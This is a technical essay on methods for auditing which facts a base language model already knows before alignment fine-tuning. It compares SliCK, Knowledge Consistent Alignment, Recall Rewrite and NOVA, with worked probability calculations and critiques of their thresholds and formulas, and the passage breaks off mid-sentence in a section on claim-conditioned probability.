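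This is good evidence that the model could readily state few of the Unknown facts. It is weaker evidence that the model lacked them, because the model would fail the test both before and after fine-tuning on any fact it holds but cannot produce. The results for Unknown and WeaklyKnown facts also differ little. SliCK counts WeaklyKnown facts as known, but the fine-tuned model missed 86% of the questions with that label.

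### Changing the prompt

The choice of examples changed PaLM 2-S's answers even when all the examples were of the right type, as the question about Toledo District shows. With only one prompt, whether the model got that question right might have depended on which examples were chosen. The MaybeKnown category would also disappear, because a single greedy answer is either right or wrong.

Removing prompts can move a question into Unknown but never out of it, because each prompt gives the model 17 chances to answer correctly. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten, the fine-tuned model did better on the questions labelled Unknown, which suggests that more facts the model already knew had been mislabelled. An audit with so few prompts would discard more useful data. Fewer prompts also make HighlyKnown easier to reach. If the greedy answer is right under 90% of all possible prompts, it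 has a 35% chance of being right under all of ten random prompts and a 59% chance under all of five.

SliCK varies the examples in the prompt but not the wording of the question. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) notes that methods for finding gaps in a model's knowledge typically assume a fixed prompt, though it also cites evidence that worked examples make models somewhat less sensitive to wording.

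Findings differ on how much the wording matters. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts containing a statement that contradicted a memorised fact. One 14-billion-parameter model never gave the memorised answer with a standard question format, but gave it 95% of the time with a template labelled "of course". By contrast, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) ran 104 statistical tests on 13 models and concluded that rephrasing did not distort its assessment of what they knew.

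The second result is closer to the conditions of an audit, where nothing in the prompt contradicts the model's memory. But it came from comparing overall performance across phrasings, and a model could score the same on two phrasings while getting different facts right. That would matter when deciding which training examples to delete, though hardly when measuring how much a model knows in total.

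### Answers that rarely come up

If a model gives an answer with probability $p$ on each try, the chance that $n$ independent tries all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

An answer that the model gives once in 100 tries on average has a $0.99^{160}$, or about 20%, chance of not appearing in 160 samples. One that it gives once in 10 tries has a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, chance of not appearing in ten. So if an answer never appears in 160 samples, an auditor can be 95% confident only that the model gives it less than about 1.9% of the time.

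The rate at which an answer appears in the samples also depends on the temperature, which is 0.5 here. This temperature squares each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If an answer is a single token with a 10% probability at a temperature of 1, and its only rival has the other 90%, its probability falls to 1.2%. The setting suits a test of what the model is inclined to say, but it makes minority answers harder to find.

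These calculations assume independent samples, but SliCK's are not, because each batch of 16 shares the same four examples. A fact that the model gives 10% of the time under one prompt in ten, and never under the others, still has an overall rate of 1%. A single prompt with 16 samples misses it with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9^{16} \approx 0.919$, so ten prompts miss it with probability $0.919^{10}$, or about 43%, more than double the figure for independent samples. In the extreme case, where one prompt in a hundred always produces the answer and the rest never do, ten prompts miss it 90% of the time, however many samples each one gets. Using 160 different prompts with one sample each would lower the miss rate to 20% in both cases.

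The method also uses the same ten prompts for every question of a given type, and one type, birthplaces, has 7,921 training questions. An unlucky choice of examples in these prompts could therefore shift thousands of labels in the same direction, and these errors wouldn't average out across the dataset. An auditor can reduce the problem with little extra work by drawing new examples for each question.

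### The right answer in different words

SliCK counts an answer as correct only if it matches the target wording exactly. To see what this missed, Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that did not match. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, two were less specific than the target and two were more specific.

This problem may be larger than it sounds because paraphrases tend to recur. A model that always writes "New York City" where the dataset has "NYC" fails all 170 comparisons and gets the label Unknown. The worked examples help by showing the expected form, but they can't prevent every mismatch.

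*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of the effect on whole questions. It sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three instruction-tuned models. On average, the target wording never appeared for 64% of the questions, but all the answers were wrong for only 56%. For the other 8% or so, a model gave a correct answer only in other words, so exact matching would have labelled the fact Unknown. For example, the dataset lists "Volvo Buses" as the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Google's Gemma 2 9B never wrote that in 1,000 attempts, though it did write "Volvo".

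The same study reports that exact matching recognised only 19–40% of correct answers, depending on the type of question. This range probably overstates the effect on SliCK's labels, because the study seems to count each distinct wording once, however often the model gives it. If a model nearly always gave the target wording but occasionally gave four other correct wordings, exact matching would recognise one of the five, or 20%.

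The researchers used another language model to judge answers that didn't exactly match the reference, and it accepted nearly all the paraphrases. But a judge sometimes accepts a wrong answer, which exact matching never does, and a single correct answer is enough for SliCK to classify a fact as known. The judge did worst on questions about manufacturers, where it wrongly accepted about 0.24% of answers. If each of 170 different wrong answers independently had that chance of being accepted, about a third of unknown facts would be classified as known. Models repeat wrong answers, so the true figure would be lower, but an auditor who replaces exact matching with a judge should probably require more than one accepted answer.

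### Lucky guesses

A model can also answer correctly without knowing the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) lists several shortcuts that produce correct answers, including words shared between question and answer, associations with a person's name, and bias from the prompt itself. Shared words could explain a model's answer that Volvo makes the Volvo B58. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) describes a model that gives Rome as Enrico Fermi's birthplace because the name sounds Italian. Fermi was born in Rome, so SliCK would count the fact as known. Prompt bias could arise within SliCK if one of the four worked examples happens to have the same answer as the real question.

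Guessing pays best when there are few plausible answers. If a model knew nothing about a musician and guessed evenly among 50 genres, the chance of at least one hit in 160 independent samples would be

$$1 - 0.98^{160} \approx 96\%.$$

With 200 countries to choose from, it would still be 55%. Extra sampling therefore helps the auditor miss fewer facts that the model holds weakly, but also leads the auditor to credit the model with more facts that it has only guessed.

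In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues sorted the question types in EntityQuestions by how easy they are to guess and whether the answer has one natural level of detail. Of the 12 types in the original SliCK training data, four are easy to guess (country, country of origin, capital and musical genre). Five more allow answers at several levels of detail, so exact matching can mark a correct answer wrong. Only the questions about spouses, children and record labels avoid both problems. The low Unknown share for country questions may partly reflect guessing, but models probably also know more about countries than about where people studied. The SliCK counts can't separate guessing from knowledge.

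Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, used a test in which lucky guesses were much less likely. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the codes of medical terms in a standard catalogue, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. They sampled 50 answers per term at a temperature of 1 and checked whether any were correct. When they trained the model on 800 of these codes, it took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn the ones it had already produced at least once and 11.4 to learn the rest. Codes that had appeared in at least 10% of samples took about one epoch. So a single correct answer in many samples can be a sign of real but weakly held knowledge, if the answer is hard to guess.

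For questions whose answers are easier to guess, an auditor could ask the same question about other subjects, real or invented, and see how often the model still gives the target answer. If a model answers "journalist" as often for other people as for Scott McGrew, its correct answer about McGrew is little evidence that it knows his occupation.

### Lighter and altered versions

Kaplan and colleagues used 20 runs per question, each with three randomly chosen examples, instead of the original 170 answers. Using more prompts makes it harder for a question to qualify as HighlyKnown. A greedy answer that is right under 90% of possible prompts has a 12% chance of being right under all 20. If each run contributed one sampled answer, a correct answer that the model gives 1% of the time would have an 82% chance of never appearing in 20 runs, so weakly held facts would be more likely to be classed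 as Unknown. For their main experiments, they trained only on the HighlyKnown and Unknown groups, which avoids many of the doubtful cases in between.

They also kept only question types for which at least 30% of the facts were HighlyKnown, which left country, capital, language of a work and country of origin. For these four types, 46.6% of the facts were HighlyKnown, 32.4% MaybeKnown, 5.3% WeaklyKnown and 15.8% Unknown. PaLM 2-S had only about 8% Unknown on the same types in the original test sets, so the lower Unknown share doesn't mean that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model knows more. *Inside-Out* classes all four types as easy to guess, so some of the facts that Kaplan's models later "forgot" may have been reliable guesses from the start.

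Other studies have kept SliCK's category names but changed what they mean. *When to Trust Context* (2025) classifies each fact by the share of 32 sampled answers that are correct, so 28 correct answers make a fact HighlyKnown and six make it WeaklyKnown. Neither count would determine the category under the original rules, which use greedy answers to separate the known categories. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) has no WeaklyKnown category and labels a fact MaybeKnown whenever the model gets it right sometimes but not always. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the labels are the same.

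*Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a more useful change, at least for auditing. It divides SliCK's Unknown category into three according to how consistently the model repeats a wrong answer. The original label doesn't distinguish a model that names a different town each time, and so lacks the fact, from one that always names the same wrong town, and so holds a false belief. Training the second model on the right answer means correcting that belief as well as adding a fact. The base model in Becker's audit had a false belief of this kind about dark matter.

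### Why long answers need a different test

Most answers in alignment datasets are longer than a name or a place. Exact matching would label nearly all of them Unknown, because two correct paragraphs about the same bridge will almost never agree word for word. A looser comparison of whole paragraphs also fails, because one label can't describe a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar claims. The model may also know a fact but leave it out of its paragraph because it wrote about something else, which is less likely when it answers a short question.

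Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that filtering long answers would require adapting SliCK and finding an effective way to compare the model's answers with the target. To measure forgetting on Alpaca, Kaplan and colleagues first had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out the examples that carried factual knowledge and reduce the content of each to a subject, a relation and an object. They then applied SliCK to a short question generated from these. The result therefore depends on which fact the larger model extracts and how the question is worded, as well as on the base model's answers. Becker and colleagues apply the same idea to every claim in a response, but replace the exact match with a judgement of whether the model's reply implies the claim.

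## Testing the claims in a long response one by one

Because exact matching fails on long answers, two teams turn each demonstration into a set of questions for the base model. Knowledge Consistent Alignment (Wan and colleagues) gives the model a short multiple-choice exam on the background to the prompt. Recall Rewrite (Becker and colleagues, 2026) splits the response into claims and asks the model about each one in five ways.

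### An exam on the background

Knowledge Consistent Alignment uses GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model, as the examiner. GPT-3.5 first classifies each prompt by whether answering it requires factual knowledge. Its instructions list eleven kinds of request that do, including history, science, law, medicine and the lives of particular people. They also include solved examples, in which comparing two phones requires facts but writing a poem about water in the style of the Tang dynasty does not, because it is "primarily a creative task". Prompts classified as not needing facts skip the exam. GPT-3.5 sees only the prompt when it makes this classification, so if someone asks for a wedding toast and the target response includes three facts about the history of champagne, those facts are not tested.

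For all other prompts, GPT-3.5 writes a reference passage. It can see the target response while writing, but is instructed to cover all the background a layman would need. It then uses the passage, without seeing the response, to write three questions with four options each and an answer key.

The base model takes the exam without having to write anything. In the code published by Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), five solved questions come before each new one. A program reads off the probability that the model gives to each letter as the next token, and takes the largest as the model's choice:

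$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o \,\in\, \{A,B,C,D\}} p_\theta(o \mid q),$$

where $q$ is the question with its options. Confidence makes no difference, since a correct letter with a 26% probability earns the same mark as one with 99%. If the share of correct choices falls below 0.67, the whole demonstration counts as a mismatch.

It is not obvious how many correct answers that takes. The paper describes a pass as answering "more than two questions correctly", which implies all three, and two out of three is 0.667, just under the threshold. But the code that builds the training data uses a cut-off of 0.6, so two correct answers are enough. A model that guesses blindly gets all three right with probability

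$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{64} \approx 1.6\%,$$

and at least two right with probability

$$3\left(\tfrac14\right)^2\tfrac34 + \left(\tfrac14\right)^3 = \tfrac{10}{64} \approx 15.6\%.$$

The same formulas show what happens to a model with some knowledge:

| Chance of answering each question correctly | Passes if all three must be right | Passes if two are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (blind guessing) | 1.6% | 15.6% |
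| 50% (can rule out two options) | 12.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 97.2% |

Three questions are too few for either pass mark to work well. Requiring three correct answers stops most guessers, but a model that answers 90% of such questions correctly would also fail more than a quarter of the time. Requiring two lets one blind guesser in six pass. With ten questions and a pass mark of seven, a blind guesser would pass 0.4% of the time and the 90% model 98.7% of the time.

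The exam's bigger problem is that it tests knowledge of the topic rather than of the claims in the response, and adding questions would not fix this. For a demonstration about the Velmar Bridge, the passage might cover the river, the type of bridge and the history of the region. The model could then get full marks without knowing the opening year, the one fact it would have to make up. Even if each question tested a different claim from the response, three questions would include the one unknown claim out of twelve only a quarter of the time. If two correct answers are enough to pass, missing that question alone would not fail the model.

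The exam's reliability also depends on what GPT-3.5 knows. One of its reference passages describes pneumonoultramicroscopicsilicovolcanoconiosis, a lung disease, as a term from chemistry. If a question had tested that line, a base model that answered correctly would have been marked wrong. The request about Direct Preference Optimization that the paper uses to illustrate mismatch raises a similar problem. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, well before the technique was published, so it could have written a sound exam on it only by relying on the target response.

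Finally, a base model may have learned an answer and still pick the wrong letter, because matching content to letters is a separate skill. Weak models are likely to be worse at it. Wan and colleagues attribute Pythia's failures on roughly 30% of the demonstrations to its small pre-training corpus, but trouble with the format may also explain some of them.

### What a haiku takes for granted

Recall Rewrite starts by splitting the target response into single facts. GPT-5 mini, a newer OpenAI model, does this and every other step except answering the questions. It acts as a curriculum designer whose students will take an exam whose only question is the prompt. The students have everyday language and common sense but no specialist knowledge, and GPT-5 mini must list everything they would need to learn to write an answer equivalent to the target response. Each item must be a full sentence that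 contains one fact and makes sense on its own.

The resulting list covers much more than the facts stated in the response, because the instructions specify six kinds of knowledge: explicit facts, unstated background facts, procedures, cultural or genre conventions, required structure, and relationships between facts. The rules of a haiku's form therefore count as claims, even if the poem states no facts. If the base model lacks that knowledge, the demonstration trains it to produce lines of a certain length without the knowledge that explains the length. Recall Rewrite can detect this gap through questions about the form. Knowledge Consistent Alignment would probably accept the haiku without testing it, as it does the Tang poem.

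Some of the items are surprisingly basic. For a demonstration about whether someone who has eaten no food today can have eaten any pizza, GPT-5 mini listed the rule that if P implies Q and Q is false, then P is false. Qwen3 4B stated this rule correctly in seven of ten answers. For a short Python program, GPT-5 mini's list included the fact that the keyword `def` begins a function definition.

Questions about code or verse test whether a model can state a rule, which is different from being able to follow it. One answer about Rust code depended on the rule that all branches of a `match` expression must produce the same type of value. Qwen3 4B stated this correctly seven times and contradicted it three times, and the item failed. The model might still write correct `match` expressions every time, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to explain the grammar. It might also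 recite the syllable counts of a haiku correctly and then get them wrong in a poem. A failed item about code or verse is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than a failed item about a date.

Before testing, the pipeline sets aside claims that need no factual knowledge and keeps them automatically. The prompt for writing questions also includes an instruction for GPT-5 mini to reject a claim if it is obvious, if any question about it would give away the answer, or if there is any doubt about its suitability. This instruction may determine which claims are set aside, since the prompt that splits the response doesn't ask for a label on claims that need no factual knowledge. If so, the 38% of claims that Becker and colleagues never tested would include some factual claims that were just hard to write questions about.

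### Five questions and ten answers

For each remaining claim, GPT-5 mini writes five questions. The questions must make sense on their own, differ in wording and avoid the claim's distinctive names, numbers and dates. If a claim has several parts, every question must require all of them. The prompt gives the base model five solved examples, each with a full-sentence answer, and the model then answers each question twice at a temperature of 0.5. That makes ten answers per claim, compared with SliCK's 170.

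GPT-5 mini then compares each answer with the claim and gives it one of three labels. An answer entails the claim if it explicitly states every part of it, in any wording. It contradicts the claim if it conflicts with any part. Any other answer is unrelated, even if it is correct but incomplete.

Let $e_j$ be the number of answers to question $j$ that entail the claim, and $d_j$ the number that contradict it. The claim counts as known if

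$$\big|\{j : e_j \ge k_e\}\big| \ge j_e \quad \text{and} \quad \big|\{j : d_j \ge k_c\}\big| \le j_c.$$

The default thresholds are $j_e = 2$, $k_e = 1$, $j_c = 2$ and $k_c = 1$. This means at least two of the five questions must get an entailing answer, and no more than two may get a contradicting one.

Becker and colleagues require two entailing questions because a question sometimes reveals too much of the claim it tests. "Which bridge over the Ost opened in 1931?" gives the model almost all of the claim that the Velmar Bridge opened in that year. They tolerate some contradictions because other questions are too open. Asked when the bridge was built, a model might correctly answer that work began in 1928, and the grader could mark this as contradicting an opening date of 1931.

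The rule is still stricter than it sounds. The model in the earlier example gave 1931 a probability of 40%, which a temperature of 0.5 raises to about 46%. All its other answers name a different year and so contradict the claim. To stay within the limit of two contradicting questions, the model has to answer at least three questions correctly both times. If it answers correctly with probability $p$, independently each time, the chance of this is

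$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} (p^2)^i (1-p^2)^{5-i},$$

or about 7% for $p = 0.46$. The model would need to be right about 71% of the time to have an even chance of passing. SliCK would almost certainly class the same fact as known.

But suppose the model is right just as often and its other answers are vague, such as "in the early twentieth century". The grader should label these unrelated, so the limit on contradictions no longer matters and the claim passes about 97% of the time. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the model's other answers. This is partly reasonable, because a model that keeps giving dates that contradict the claim is a worse candidate for confident training than one that is only imprecise. But it also means that "known" does not correspond to any fixed rate of correct answers. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no label leaves out partial knowledge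 and sensitivity to phrasing.

### Dark matter and Warsaw

Becker's team published the count of answers for a number of claims, all from Qwen3 4B:

| Claim | Entailing | Contradicting | Unrelated | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe | 0 | 10 | 0 | Unknown |
| A quoted verse comes from the song "Dear Prudence" | 0 | 10 | 0 | Unknown |
| The Beatles performed "Dear Prudence" | 10 | 0 | 0 | Known |
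| Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596 | 7 | 3 | 0 | Unknown |
| The capital of the Commonwealth moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596 | 4 | 0 | 6 | Known |
| Training teaches a large language model to process and generate human language | 2 | 0 | 8 | Unknown |

The dark matter claim clearly fails both parts of the rule, since none of the five questions produced an entailing answer and all five produced contradictions. Every other factual claim in the same response passed with at least eight entailing answers out of ten. Testing each claim identified the one number that the model had confused with another, which an exam on dark matter might well have missed.

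A gap in a model's knowledge can be narrow. A user quoted a verse from "Dear Prudence" and asked which song it came from, and Qwen3 4B answered U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times. The demonstration required identifying the title from the verse and the band from the title, but the model could only do the latter, naming the Beatles.

The Warsaw claim failed because its questions asked for both the city and the year, since questions had to require every part of the claim. The response had already named Warsaw as the capital in a separate claim that passed, so this claim added only the year, and nine of the ten answers gave 1596. But three questions each got an answer with the wrong city (Lwów, Kraków or Lublin), and the rule allows only two such questions. If two of those wrong answers had come from the same question, the claim would have passed.

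The claim about the move from Kraków passed with only four entailing answers out of ten. Its questions mentioned Kraków as the old capital, which ruled out one wrong answer and may have helped the model find the right one. The pipeline therefore kept this claim but cut one with almost the same content that the model got right seven times in ten. The instruction to test every part of a claim is sensible when the whole claim is new, but it backfires when the response has already supplied one of the parts. The question writer can see the full response, so a better instruction might be to ask only for what the claim adds.

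The claim about large language models failed because of the grader, which labelled eight answers unrelated because they described "language models" or "natural language processing models" without the word "large". The two entailing answers must have come from the same question, because entailing answers to two different questions, with no contradictions, would have been enough to pass. The model very likely had this knowledge.

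### The audit of Open Assistant

In the Open Assistant audit, Becker and colleagues tested 39,853 claims, about 11 or 12 per demonstration. This required well over 100 answers from the base model for each demonstration. They classified 8,199 of the claims (20.6%) as unknown to Qwen3 4B.

By the paper's counts, 1,134 responses had no unknown claims: 1,127 that the pipeline rewrote and seven that it replaced with a refusal. The other 2,333, about two thirds of the dataset, had at least one. A developer who dropped every demonstration with an unknown claim would therefore lose most of the data, though only about 13% of all the claims are unknown. This is the main practical argument for testing individual claims rather than whole responses, whatever the developer then does with the claims that fail.

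The researchers also tried other thresholds on the same answers:

| Entailing answers required | Contradictions allowed | Claims classified as known |
|---|---|---|
| At least one, on two questions (default) | On up to two questions | 79.4% |
| At least one, on two questions | None | 62.3% |
| At least one, on two questions | Any number | 84.7% |
| At least one, on one question | On up to two questions | 83.2% |
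| Both answers, on three questions | On up to two questions | 53.6% |

Comparing the rows shows why claims failed. With no limit on contradictions, 15.3% of claims (about 6,100) still fail because fewer than two questions drew an entailing answer. The model recovered the other 2,100 or so unknown claims, like the Warsaw one, from two or more questions but contradicted them on three or more. About 6,800 of the claims that the default setting keeps drew contradictions on one or two questions. They pass only because the setting tolerates up to two contradictions, and they make up more than a fifth of all claims classified as known. Some will be real knowledge tested with a badly worded question, and others will be facts the model only partly knows.

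Becker and colleagues report two figures that give some idea of how many claims the audit wrongly removed. Of the 8,199 claims removed as unknown, 1,575 (19.2%) never drew a contradicting answer, and 392 (4.8%) drew at least six entailing answers out of ten. The two groups can't overlap, because six entailing answers must come from at least three different questions, and a claim with that many could fail only through contradictions. Together they make up 24% of the removed claims.

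However, that 24% is not an error rate. The group of 392 probably contains many mistakes, since the model stated those claims more often than not. The group of 1,575 is harder to interpret because it includes pedantic decisions like the one about large language models, but a model that knows nothing about a subject may also give vague answers that don't contradict the claim. The figures also leave out errors among the other 76%, where the questions or the grader may have failed less visibly.

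They also don't cover claims that the audit wrongly kept. Neither paper reports having people check a random sample of questions and verdicts, so we can't tell how often either method is right. Such a check would be fairly easy, because Becker's team has published the claims, questions, answers and labels. The team also suggests using several models to write and grade the questions, to separate the effects of any one examiner model from what the base model knows.

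OLMo 3 7B, a second base model, produced entailing answers 70.6% of the time, compared with 62.5% for Qwen3 4B. It gave fewer unrelated answers (15.3% compared with 25.1%) and slightly more contradictory ones (14.1% compared with 12.4%). The difference may just be style, with OLMo writing fuller sentences that satisfy a strict grader more often. The share of claims classified as known was still almost the same for the two models. Requiring only two entailing questions seems to offset much of the difference in their answers, which is a point in the rule's favour.

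### Choosing an answer and producing one

Multiple choice also tests a different ability, since the model only has to recognize the right answer among four options, while Recall Rewrite tests whether it can produce the answer unaided. If an exam offered 1931, 1932, 1933 and 1934 as opening years for the Velmar Bridge, the model from the earlier example would probably choose 1931, though it would have about a 7% chance of passing Recall Rewrite on the same fact. If the wrong options were 1780, 1850 and 2010, a model that knew roughly when people built bridges of that kind could choose correctly without ever having learned the date.

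Open questions are also harder to pass by luck, but less so when a model repeats the same guess. A model that guessed afresh among four equally likely answers each time would pass Recall Rewrite only about 0.2% of the time. If it picked one of the four at random and stuck to it, it would pass a quarter of the time. Models do tend to repeat themselves, as Qwen3 4B did when it gave 27% for dark matter in every answer. Asking more questions about the same fact won't catch a consistent lucky guess, but an exam on three separate facts gives the model three chances to be wrong.

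Recall is more relevant than recognition here, because a demonstration trains the model to write the answer without options to choose from. If the model can only recognise a fact, it would have to guess it when writing. However, a strict recall test will discard some facts that the model knows but cannot readily produce.

Knowledge Consistent Alignment probably keeps too many unknown claims, because it tests few of them and tests them leniently, while Recall Rewrite probably removes too many known ones. Gekhman's regression suggests that these two mistakes do about the same harm, at least for short trivia questions, so an auditor can't assume that the stricter method is safer.

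An auditor could also combine the two kinds of question. When the model's answers to open questions are vague but never wrong, as with the 1,575 claims that drew no contradictions, a few multiple-choice questions with plausible wrong options would help show whether it knows the fact. If it reliably picks the right option, the problem was probably in the wording or the grading, and the claim could stay. If it does no better than chance, the auditor has a much better reason to flag the claim than an open answer that left out an adjective.

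## Scoring familiarity from agreement and probability

Knowledge Consistent Alignment and Recall Rewrite both need a second model to write fair questions about each demonstration. Other audits don't need these questions. Some compare the base model's responses to a prompt with one another and with the target response. Others use the probabilities the base model assigns to the words of the target response, or its internal activations as it reads them.

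### How far ten responses spread

*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called NOVA, which scores the prompt and the target response separately. For both scores, the base model first generates ten responses to the prompt at a temperature of 0.7, given a few worked examples.

The score for the prompt, which can be called the agreement score, assumes that a model that knows what to say will say much the same thing each time. Comparing the wording would miss paraphrases, so NOVA compares internal representations. As the network processes a response, it produces a vector for each token at each layer, called a hidden state. NOVA keeps the one for the last token at the last layer. In Llama 3 8B, one of the study's main models, this vector has $d = 4096$ dimensions. The $K = 10$ responses therefore give ten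 vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$ with an average $\mu$, and their covariance matrix records how far they spread and in which directions:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(e_i - \mu)(e_i - \mu)^\top.$$

NOVA treats the vectors as draws from a multivariate Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and takes its differential entropy, a measure of spread for continuous quantities:

$$F_{\text{ins}} = \tfrac12 \log\det\Sigma + \tfrac{d}{2}(\log 2\pi + 1).$$

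A low value means that the responses lie close together, which NOVA interprets as familiarity with the prompt.

But a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. Qwen3 4B put dark matter's share at 27% in all ten of its answers, so their vectors would probably lie close together and the prompt would look familiar. In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) use EigenScore, which is closely related to the agreement score. They acknowledge that consistency measures miss these self-consistent hallucinations, and try to reduce the problem by capping the most extreme 0.2% of values at each end of a neuron's range, which tends to make the model less overconfident. NOVA instead adds a comparison with the target response.

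### Which group the target belongs to

That comparison produces the match score. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small model trained to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. NOVA treats two responses as equivalent if each entails the other, and it groups equivalent responses into clusters. It then checks the target response against every response in the same way. If cluster $m$ contains $k_m$ responses, of which $k'_m$ are equivalent to the target, the target joins the cluster with the largest share $k'_m / k_m$. The match score is that cluster's share of all the responses:

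$$F_{\text{res}} = \frac{k_{\text{target}}}{K}.$$

Suppose the prompt asks when the Velmar Bridge opened, and the target response is "It opened to traffic in 1931".

| Cluster | Responses | Judged equivalent to the target | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1931 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Opened in 1932 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Opened in 1933 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The target joins the 1931 cluster, so its match score is 5/10, or 0.5. The vote made up for the NLI model missing one of the five matching responses. If the target had contained 1933 instead and the NLI model had recognised both matches, the score would have been 0.2.

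Voting by share can also go wrong. If one of the 1931 responses adds that construction took three years, the NLI model may put it in a cluster of its own. If the model then wrongly labels that response as equivalent to the target, its cluster has a share of 1/1, which is higher than the 3/4 for the remaining four, and the match score drops to 0.1.

A worse problem arises when no response matches, because every share is then 0 and the clusters tie. Si and colleagues say that the score should be close to 0 in this case, but their formula doesn't produce that. A program that breaks the tie by taking the first cluster would return that cluster's size. All ten answers to the dark matter question were the same wrong figure, so they would form a single cluster and get a perfect match score of 1. The method needs a separate rule that sets the score to 0 when no response matches.

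The match score also suits short answers better than long ones. Two texts entail each other only if neither adds anything, so a target response with four claims matches a generated one only if both make the same four. A model could know all four and still mention only three. NOVA doesn't split responses into claims, so its score can't distinguish an omitted claim from one the model doesn't know.

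NOVA's highest and lowest familiarity rankings show a similar bias in Alpaca, the general-instruction dataset that Kaplan's team also used. The highest-ranked example asked for the opposite of "assured", with the answer "Doubtful". The lowest-ranked asked for five songs for a summer night's party, and the target response listed tracks by Billie Eilish, Ed Sheeran, Drake and others. A model could know all of those songs and still write ten different playlists. Low familiarity can therefore mean that a prompt has many good answers, not that the model lacks a fact. An auditor could limit this error by scoring only prompts that ask for specific information.

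### The missing logarithms

NOVA combines the two scores by division:

$$F_{\text{familiarity}} = \frac{F_{\text{res}}}{F_{\text{ins}}}.$$

It then averages each demonstration's rank on this ratio with its rank on a separate quality measure, and keeps the top few per cent for training. A good match and a small spread are both meant to raise the ratio, but the mathematics behind this has several problems.

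The paper's simplified formula for the agreement score is $\frac12\sum_i \lambda_i + G$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ (its spread along each principal direction) and $G$ is the constant $\frac{d}{2}(\log 2\pi + 1)$. But a determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so its logarithm is the sum of *their logarithms*:

$$F_{\text{ins}} = \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\lambda_i + G.$$

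The two versions can differ on which responses are more spread out. With two dimensions, eigenvalues of 5 and 0.01 have a larger sum than eigenvalues of 2 and 2, but their logarithms have a smaller sum (about −3.0, compared with 1.4).

The corrected formula doesn't work as it stands either. Ten vectors can spread in at most nine independent directions around their average, so at least 4,087 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are zero. The determinant is therefore zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity for every prompt.

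The usual fix is to add a small number $\alpha$ to every eigenvalue. Chen and colleagues do this with $\alpha = 0.001$, and they use a $K \times K$ matrix of the relationships between responses instead of the $d \times d$ matrix:

$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac1K \log\det(\Sigma_K + \alpha I_K) = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are now the eigenvalues after adding $\alpha$. If the ten centred vectors all have length 1, the score is about −6.0 when they are identical and about 0 when they are all at right angles. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, uses the same value of $\alpha$ in its version of EigenScore, though it averages the hidden states of all the tokens in a response whereas Chen's team uses only the last.

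Differential entropy, unlike the entropy of discrete options, can be negative. This does not matter when EigenScore is used alone, but NOVA divides by its agreement score, so a negative score would reverse its ranking. With 0.001 added to each eigenvalue of NOVA's larger matrix, the 4,087 empty directions contribute about −14,100 to the agreement score, while $G$ adds only about 5,800. No realistic spread in the other nine directions could make the total positive. A target response that matched all ten generated responses would then get a ratio slightly below zero and rank below one that matched none, whose ratio would be zero.

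The study's appendix gives the number of responses, the temperature and the NLI model, but it doesn't mention any such correction. The published examples suggest that the denominator was positive, since the one-word answer "Doubtful" ranked first and the playlist last. Si and colleagues also write that the agreement score approaches $G$ when responses are highly consistent, which is true if the eigenvalues are summed as printed but not if their logarithms are. So they may have run the formula as printed. The result would be a usable measure, because the sum of the eigenvalues is the total variance and is never negative, but it would not be an entropy. Its influence on the ratio would depend on the size of the variance relative to 5,800. If the variance was much smaller, the ranking would follow the match score almost exactly. Si and colleagues promised to release their code, which would show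 which formula they used.

NOVA reduced hallucinations in the trained models, but this doesn't show that the agreement score measures entropy. An auditor who wants to use both scores could replace the agreement score with EigenScore and average the two sets of ranks, as NOVA already does to combine familiarity with quality. Ranks are always positive, so this avoids dividing by a negative number.

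### What the model might have written instead

A language model gives a probability to each word of a text, even if someone else wrote it. The simplest way to score a claim is to multiply the probabilities of its words, but a low result may only mean that the sentence could have continued in many ways. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) separates three sources of uncertainty. The model may be unsure what kind of information to give next (someone's year of graduation or field of study), how to word it ("art" or "painting"), or which fact is right ("painting" or "sculpture"), and only the last is relevant to whether the claim is true.

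Their measure, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to isolate it. For each word $x_j$ in a claim, the method takes the ten words that the model considers most likely at that point. It puts each alternative in place of the original, and an NLI model compares the two versions. An alternative that entails the original counts as the same fact in other words. One that contradicts it counts as a rival fact, and a neutral one counts as a change of subject, which the score ignores. The score for a word is

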